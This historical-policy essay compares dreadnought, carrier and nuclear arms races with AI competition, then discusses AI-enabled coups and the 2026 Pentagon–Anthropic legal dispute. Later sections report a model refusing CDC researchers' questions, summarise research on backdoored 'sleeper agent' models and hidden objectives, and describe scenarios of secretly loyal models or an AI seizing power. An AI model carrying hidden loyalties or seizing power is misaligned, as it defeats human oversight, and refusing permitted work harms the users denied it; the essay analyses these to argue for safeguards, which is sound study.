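By August 1914, European countries had built 76 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, and the United States and Japan had built eight each. Each ship cost £2 million to £3 million, more than most states could afford.

### Five navies fix their shares

The First World War ended the Anglo-German race, and German sailors sank most of their own fleet in June 1919. Britain, the United States and Japan were already beginning a new race. President Woodrow Wilson had proposed more than 50 additional major warships, which would have made the American fleet larger than the British one (Somogyi and Blanton 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*). The United States was richer than its rivals and could have won this race, but it was in a deep recession and voters did not want to pay. The other governments were also short of money.

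Five countries signed a treaty in Washington in February 1922. His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives these limits on total tonnage:

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
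| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Squaring the shares in the battleship column gives an effective number of 4.1 navies. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap their other battleships. All five countries agreed not to build any above 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, not to start any new ones for ten years.

The treaty also affected countries that had not signed. The five signatories could still build battleships for them, up to the same size limit, but could not give or sell them ships from their own navies. A signatory at war could no longer use a warship it was building for another country, as Britain had done in 1914.

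Japan disliked its smaller share, but its naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in making the Americans reduce their fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. In an unlimited race, the much larger American economy would probably have left Japan with less than the 60 percent of American tonnage that the treaty allowed. Distance also helped Japan, as in Boulding's model. If the United States kept a quarter of its battleships in the Atlantic, and the rest lost a fifth of their strength crossing the Pacific, the two fleets would be equal off Japan. The treaty helped preserve this advantage by banning new American and British bases across much of the western Pacific.

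The Washington Naval Treaty restrained battleship building for more than a decade, partly because battleships are hard to hide. Navies then competed in cruisers, submarines and other ships that the treaty did not limit in number. Japan announced in 1934 that it would not renew the naval limits, and they lapsed for Japan at the end of 1936. The treaty kept a balance while all three large navies preferred its limits to the cost of a race, but it could not make Japan keep accepting third place.

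### Aircraft carriers

Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and American and Japanese carriers followed in 1922. The design was not much of a secret, and a British mission began training Japan's naval pilots in 1921.

The Washington Treaty gave all three navies a reason to build more aircraft carriers. They had nearly used up their battleship allowances but had hardly touched their carrier allowances, and each could convert two capital ships, including unfinished ones, into large carriers. Somogyi and Blanton think these rules did much to encourage carrier building.

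Britain lost its lead in aircraft carriers, and by the late 1930s the American and Japanese navies had stronger carrier forces. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz blames the British navy's attachment to battleships. It wanted aircraft mainly to observe where its battleships' shells fell, while the American and Japanese navies learned to attack with them. Britain also fell behind because the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the period between the wars.

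Japan used six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when the US Navy had three in the Pacific. Japan probably had the best carrier force in the world by then, and its skill in using carriers gave it an early advantage. But it could not replace its losses fast enough, and American industry overwhelmed it, completing 17 large Essex-class carriers before the war ended.

The United States has long had by far the largest carrier fleet, now about 11 large carriers. China commissioned its third in November 2025, and no other country has more than two. USS Gerald R. Ford, from the newest American class, cost about $13 billion without its aircraft. A navy also needs escorts and supply ships, and about three carriers to keep one at sea, because the others are under repair or in training.

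Aircraft carriers are rare partly because they are hard to operate, not only because they are expensive. The crew must launch and recover aircraft from a moving deck, often at night, while the ship coordinates with the rest of the fleet. In 1998 a Chinese buyer paid Ukraine $20 million for an unfinished Soviet carrier, which entered service only in 2012. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to become competent. The Soviet Union, which could build very complicated weapons, tried for decades and failed. In Horowitz's adoption theory, carriers are both expensive and hard for a military to absorb.

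Several smaller navies, including those of Argentina, Brazil and India, bought British-built light carriers after 1945. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina withdrew its only carrier to coastal waters after a British submarine sank one of its cruisers. Argentina could not protect the carrier, so counting carriers would overstate how far carrier power had spread.

Horowitz warns that, with AI, the United States could repeat Britain's mistake of inventing a technology that others learn to use better. His example is the X-47B, an experimental American drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The US military did not fund it as a working weapon, which he attributes to resistance inside the armed forces.

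### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first nuclear bomb in July 1945. The wartime project had cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went to plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium, which are harder to obtain than a bomb design.

The American monopoly lasted until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. For most of that time the stockpile was very small:

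| Year | Department of Energy (1993) | Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The Department of Energy released its official figures after decades of secrecy. Gartner gives higher numbers in a standard collection of historical statistics. His numbers may be higher because the military stored bombs in pieces, so a count of parts could exceed the number of usable weapons. In the spring of 1947 none of the bombs was fully assembled. In both series, the arsenal became large only in the last year or so of the monopoly.

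A state that is about to lose its monopoly on a weapon has a motive for preventive war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common among American officials and officers, though much of his evidence comes from after 1949.

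The United States had several reasons not to attack. It had few bombs and few aircraft that could deliver them, and it did not know where all the Soviet nuclear sites were. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned bombing of 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. American leaders would also have had to start another world war soon after the last one and kill millions of civilians in a country that had recently been an ally.

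In July 1949 American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. An attempt at international control had already failed. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all atomic resources under an international authority, but it would have kept its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union objected, especially to the proposed inspections.

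The nuclear monopoly gave the United States little control over what the Soviet Union did. Czech communists took power with Soviet support in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal. The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin wanted one. The monopoly was far from a decisive strategic advantage, at least while the United States had few bombs and the Soviet Union had a huge army.

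### Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first bomb. David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, because the country still had to find uranium and build reactors.

The United States kept its lead in nuclear warheads long after it lost its monopoly. Its stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, and the Soviet Union did not overtake it until the late 1970s. The lead had stopped mattering much well before then, because enough Soviet weapons would have survived any American attack to destroy the United States in return.

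Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea followed. South Africa also built six bombs and then dismantled them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

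Even among the nine nuclear-armed states, two have dominated warhead production. Kristensen and Norris (2013) calculated in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the United States had built 53 percent of all warheads, the Soviet Union and Russia 44 percent, and the other seven 3 percent combined. The effective number of producers was therefore about 2.1.

Cost explains why poor countries have no nuclear weapons, but Germany, Japan and Canada could afford them and have none either. Many states that could afford a programme relied on an American promise to defend them. The United States also pressed its allies not to build their own weapons. South Korea and Taiwan began secret programmes but stopped after the United States objected, since they depended on its protection and could hardly ignore it.

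In *Nuclear Politics* (2017), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a state that an ally protects well has little need for a bomb, while a weak state without protection may face an attack before it finishes one. That leaves a narrow group of states likely to build a bomb, those that feel threatened but are strong enough, or have a strong enough ally, to deter an attack while they build.

Military strikes on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme, which war and inspections ended in the 1990s. The 2025 strikes on Iran damaged its programme but likewise made what remained harder to observe.

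The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member except the five early nuclear powers to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because states that didn't want a bomb anyway were the most willing to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that membership made a weapons programme less likely. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb.

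As with carriers, money and a known design were not enough to guarantee success, and some nuclear programmes failed. Jacques Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that successful projects begun before 1970 took about seven years, while later ones took about 17, even though the science was much better known by then. He blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists.

The Soviet Union and the United States wrote much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, at the height of their own arms race. Neither had been able to stop the other from getting the bomb, but both gained by keeping it from everyone else. The naval powers of 1922 had a similar shared interest. A race can therefore end the leader's monopoly and still leave nearly all other states out:

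| Weapon | Time until a rival had one | When a rival drew level with the first mover | States that have ever had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | Under 3 years | 1922, by treaty | About 14 |
| Aircraft carrier | Under 4 years | By the late 1930s | About 15 |
| Nuclear bomb | 4 years | Late 1970s | 10 |

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several people who work on AI treat nuclear arms control as a model for controlling AI. In 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The comparison works best for the physical inputs. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few expensive plants that are hard to copy, and American export controls on chips resemble the limits on nuclear exports. Training a leading model also costs far more than most states can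 pay.

The nuclear comparison works less well for what states do with the technology. A bomb earns no money, so only a government with a military reason wants one, and the United States could refuse to share its designs even with Britain without losing customers. An AI developer needs to sell its models to pay for the next one. Horowitz compares AI with railways, which businesses built across Europe to move goods. By the mid-nineteenth century every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, and Prussia gained an advantage only by being the first to combine them well.

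Verification is the most disputed part of the comparison. In the Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, while military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and business secrets. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concludes that checking how states use AI chips could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was, if governments first develop ways to inspect chips without revealing what else their owners do with them.

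The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Baker's conclusion depends on inspection methods that did not exist when he wrote. His conclusion also applies more to large training runs than to a finished model running on a few chips. The history of the American nuclear monopoly suggests that outside observers can fail to track even a nuclear program, which is easier to detect. American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by about four years. It learned of the test only because aircraft collected radioactive dust from it, a kind of trace that an AI developer does not leave when it finishes a powerful model in secret.

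Vaynman and Volpe suggest a cartel instead of a universal treaty. Leading states and companies would agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies would have a reason to join if members kept outsiders out of profitable markets. The cartel might make the rivalry safer, but like the Washington Treaty, it would let the leading actors write rules for everyone else and would probably help them stay ahead.

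AI is also much easier to copy. Even with a complete bomb design from its spies, the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only chips to run it. Developers also regularly publish models that would have been among the best in the world a year earlier, while nuclear powers do not give away their older weapons. It is therefore plausible that others could be excluded from training the most capable models, as with nuclear weapons, but not that they could be excluded from using somewhat older ones.

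Extra nuclear weapons soon stop adding much deterrence. In 2013 Britain had about 225 warheads and Russia had about 8,500, or 38 times as many, yet Britain could still deter an attack. In contests between AI systems, such as attacking and defending computer networks, the better system tends to win, so a developer with one thirty-eighth of its rival's compute has no comparable protection.

In the dreadnought race, newer battleships outclassed Dreadnought itself within about five years, so a navy had to keep building to keep its place, and the side with more revenue stayed ahead. A leader in AI must also keep buying to stay ahead, because most of the world's compute is less than a year old. If a new kind of chip made all the existing ones worthless, it would hurt the United States less than one might expect given its large stock, as long as its companies could still buy most of the new chips.

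## Who controls the machines inside a state

The dreadnought race gave German taxpayers some power over their government, because parliament could reject the taxes that paid for ships, as it did with the inheritance tax of 1909. Rulers who compete abroad have usually had to ask people at home for money, work and military service, and those people could refuse or demand something in return. Autonomous weapons and AI workers may one day do much of what those people do. A government that buys them to keep up with a foreign rival could then also stop depending on its own soldiers and officials, which would concentrate power within the state even if the balance between states didn't change.

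### Cheap weapons and popular power

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell argued in the essay *You and the Atomic Bomb* that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic ones. He expected the atomic bomb to leave two or three huge states dividing the world between them, unwilling to attack one another and safe from revolt.

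Data on armies fit his rule badly. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. In years of war, these states had on average 1.8 percent of their people in the military in the seventeenth century, 1.6 percent in the eighteenth and 1.7 percent in the nineteenth. The average doubled to 3.4 percent in the twentieth century, mostly because of the two world wars. Armed forces took in the largest share of the people in the age of tanks and bombers, when many countries also gave the vote to women and poorer men.

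Onorato and colleagues attribute mass armies mainly to the railway. Earlier armies largely lived off the land they crossed, so an army of millions would have starved. France first moved troops by rail on a large scale in 1859. In wars after that year, great powers had about 2 million more people under arms, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when accurate cruise missiles became practical, the share fell back by a similar amount. The French Revolution, which many scholars treat as the start of the mass army, made no measurable difference across the 13 states. The missile result is the weakest, since great powers fought few wars after 1970.

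The number of people a weapon needs seems to affect who holds power more than its price does. A railway network costs far more than a stock of muskets, yet railways made armies need more people. Athenian warships were expensive, but each needed about 170 rowers, and a fifth-century BC critic of Athenian democracy wrote that the poor had power in the city because they rowed its ships.

Small autonomous drones break the link Orwell drew between cheap weapons and popular power. They are cheap, like rifles, but nobody has to carry them. A leader who wants to use 100,000 rifles must persuade or force 100,000 people to fight, while 100,000 drones at $1,000 each cost $100 million and need a much smaller staff. Rebels can buy drones too, but a government can usually buy more and can stop imports at the border.

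### Did soldiers win the vote?

If rulers grant rights in return for military service, the vote should follow universal conscription, meaning a draft that the rich cannot buy their way out of. Onorato and colleagues date its introduction in each great power, and the dates can be set beside those of manhood suffrage:

| State | Universal conscription | Vote for all or nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
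| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1867 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |

The vote came second in six of the seven, by anywhere from 2 to 54 years. The long gaps are weak evidence, because the vote was spreading in countries of all kinds. The vote also did not always bring power. Germany's parliament could refuse taxes but could not dismiss the chancellor, and the Bolsheviks closed Russia's elected assembly after one day in January 1918.

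Some laws tied the vote directly to military service. Italy's 1912 reform gave illiterate men under 30 the vote only if they had done military service. In 1918, Britain let men who had served in the war vote at 19, two years earlier than other men.

Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni have a theory of why elites would make such concessions, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). They argue that once states relied on conscripts instead of mercenaries, elites provided more public services and took less for themselves so that people would accept fighting. Elites also tried to make the population more uniform, so the bargain was partly coercive. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already have rights may be more willing to fight.

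The bargain also did not always include political rights. China's communists won over peasants with land in the 1940s, and the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany raised some of the largest armies in history without free elections. Mass armies seem to have given people bargaining power, but many rulers avoided granting political rights in return.

Soldiers can also refuse orders. In March 1917 the garrison of Petrograd joined the crowds it was supposed to disperse, and the tsar abdicated within days. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government replaced him, and other units obeyed.

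Suppose a ruler needs ten commanders to act against a crowd, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is only 35 percent. If ten copies of one AI model command the units instead, and the copies all make the same choice, a 10 percent chance of refusal leaves a 90 percent chance that all ten obey. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but commanders are less alike than copies of one model. The copies could also all refuse if their developer had trained them to, so whoever controls the training would make the decision that thousands of soldiers once made separately.

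Rulers might also come to need taxpayers less. A government that owned the data centres and robots producing most of a country's income would resemble one that relies on oil revenue. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and found in 2011 that oil had not made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one.

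None of this has happened yet on a large scale, and armies that use drones still need many trained people.

### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer networks. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI developers.

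The first route is to make the machines openly loyal to one leader. An army that fears falling behind a rival replaces soldiers with machines before anyone has settled whose orders the machines should refuse. A head of state then insists that they put the commander-in-chief's orders above the law. If he later ignores an election result, no soldiers are left to disobey him. Strikes by officials and workers would also lose much of their force if AI could do their jobs.

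In the second route, the head of an AI developer could have the company's AI systems train the next model to be secretly loyal to him. That model would help train its successors the same way, until the army installed one of them in its weapons. Few people would need to know, because AI systems would do most of the work.

Experiments show that parts of this are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, did not. An army that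 rents a model and never sees how the developer trained it would be in the fourth team's position.

The third route is exclusive access, in which a few leaders could keep the most capable model for themselves, perhaps on security grounds, and use it to design weapons, find gaps in the constitution or take over drones that the army already owns. They might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest stayed in barracks. Developers already use their best models internally for months before release, though many employees have access to them.

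Davidson and colleagues propose that developers write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several outside parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

One objection is that coups almost never happen in rich democracies. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever collapsed. If rich democracies are safe because a coup needs the cooperation of too many people, AI could remove that protection. It would change less if they are safe because even the losers of an election live well and expect to win another.

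The plotters might also lose control of their machines. A comment under *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the paper, argues that they would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check. An AI system with its own goals could take power instead. This risk might deter careful plotters, but it makes a reckless attempt more dangerous.

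The safeguards depend partly on the people they are meant to restrain. A head of state can cancel the contract with a second supplier, and a company's chief executive usually decides which auditors to admit. The safeguards are therefore most useful if legislators and courts impose them early, while leaders still need other people's help.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A model that refuses some orders can protect citizens from a coup, but an army may see the same model as an unreliable weapon. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over this in 2026.

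The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

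That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI made possible. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

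Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's capabilities but said the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The act, a 1950 law, gives the president power over private production.

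Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made formal designations under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

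The California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The government had first argued that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery. It later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, but still said it could not trust the company. The court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. It noted that days before Hegseth called the company a danger, he had threatened to treat it as essential to national security. The court also said that the department was free to choose another supplier.

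On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The laws differ in whose actions count as a risk:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | An adversary's | Anyone's |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic | For the government |
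| State in late November 2026 | The court has permanently blocked the designation | The designation is in force, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The appeals court's majority did not require bad intent, though the dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The California court had given the refusals less weight because the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

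The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements. The department can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts. A contractor has to remove them only if a contracting officer tells it to in writing, and the California ruling still blocks the wider measures.

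On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

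### What each side could do to the other

Losing the contract was a small threat to Anthropic. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of what the company may pay xAI for compute. The ban on dealing with contractors was a much larger threat. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main suppliers of compute, both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If the government had enforced the ban in full, the two companies might have had to choose between Anthropic and their military business. A developer that rents its chips is therefore vulnerable to any government that can pressure the companies it rents from.

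Anthropic had less power over how the department used its model than the dispute suggests. It could not enforce its written restrictions, because it could neither see what the department did with Claude nor stop it. But the department could not easily stop using Claude immediately. It required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, and Segal reports that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran when the designation came.

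Developers also know more about their models than the officials who buy or regulate them. Segal notes that the US government spent $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in 2025, while private American investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024. The same imbalance affects international rules for military AI. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that governments that don't know enough to judge companies' advice can end up depending on it, even if they keep the formal right to decide.

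Segal writes that the Communist Party is clearly in command of China's technology companies. He considers this stable relationship an advantage for China in its competition with the United States. The Party's command also means that a Chinese developer could hardly refuse its government in public and then sue it.

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that elected leaders should decide how to fight a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. The argument is strong when the law is clear and the government obeys it. It is weaker when the government changes the law, or interprets it alone and in secret, as Davidson and colleagues fear.

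### One project or several

The race with China gives governments a reason to take over AI development entirely. Supporters of the dominance doctrine believe that the first state to build superintelligence can dominate all the others. If they are right, every month of the lead matters and theft could be disastrous. A single secret project would be easier to guard than several companies, and it would be accountable to an elected government instead of to shareholders.

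Amadori and colleagues point out that a state that wins such a race might not remain stable internally. A single project would have one chain of command, and secrecy would hide it from the people best placed to object. As vice president, Harry Truman was not told what the wartime atomic bomb project was for. He learned only after he became president in April 1945, by which time Soviet spies had been reporting on it for years.

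Having several competing developers does not automatically restrain a government either. Suppose four companies could each supply a model for an operation, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing. If the government needs only one of them, the operation can go ahead 94 percent of the time. If it needs all four, because one company's model commands the drones and the others' models must approve its orders, the operation can go ahead 6 percent of the time. Competition therefore weakens each company's veto, as Hegseth told Amodei, unless the government has designed its systems to require more than one supplier's approval.

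Hegseth's order of 9 January also weakened competition as a check by requiring every supplier to accept the same clause, so none could sell to the Pentagon on stricter terms. Developers can still refuse to sell if, like Anthropic, they earn most of their money elsewhere. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so people inside rival companies may resist together even when the companies compete.

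Rival AI developers are a better check on one another. A chief executive who planned to seize power would face competitors with models nearly as good, and the government, the courts or journalists could use those models to look for signs of a plot. This works only while the developers' models are close in capability and some of the defenders can get advanced models. If one developer gained a long lead, or the developers merged into one project, the check would be gone.

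Secrecy is easier to justify for model weights and training methods, which a foreign rival could copy, than for the rules about whose orders a military model obeys. A government could guard the weights in a few secure data centres and still let legislators, judges and independent auditors inspect those rules and test whether the model follows them. After the Second World War, Congress did something similar with the atomic bomb, keeping the designs secret but putting the programme under a civilian commission and creating a congressional committee to supervise it. Giving more people access would increase the risk of a leak, and inspections would take some time, but preserving a lead of a few months does not justify letting one person command an army that cannot refuse orders.
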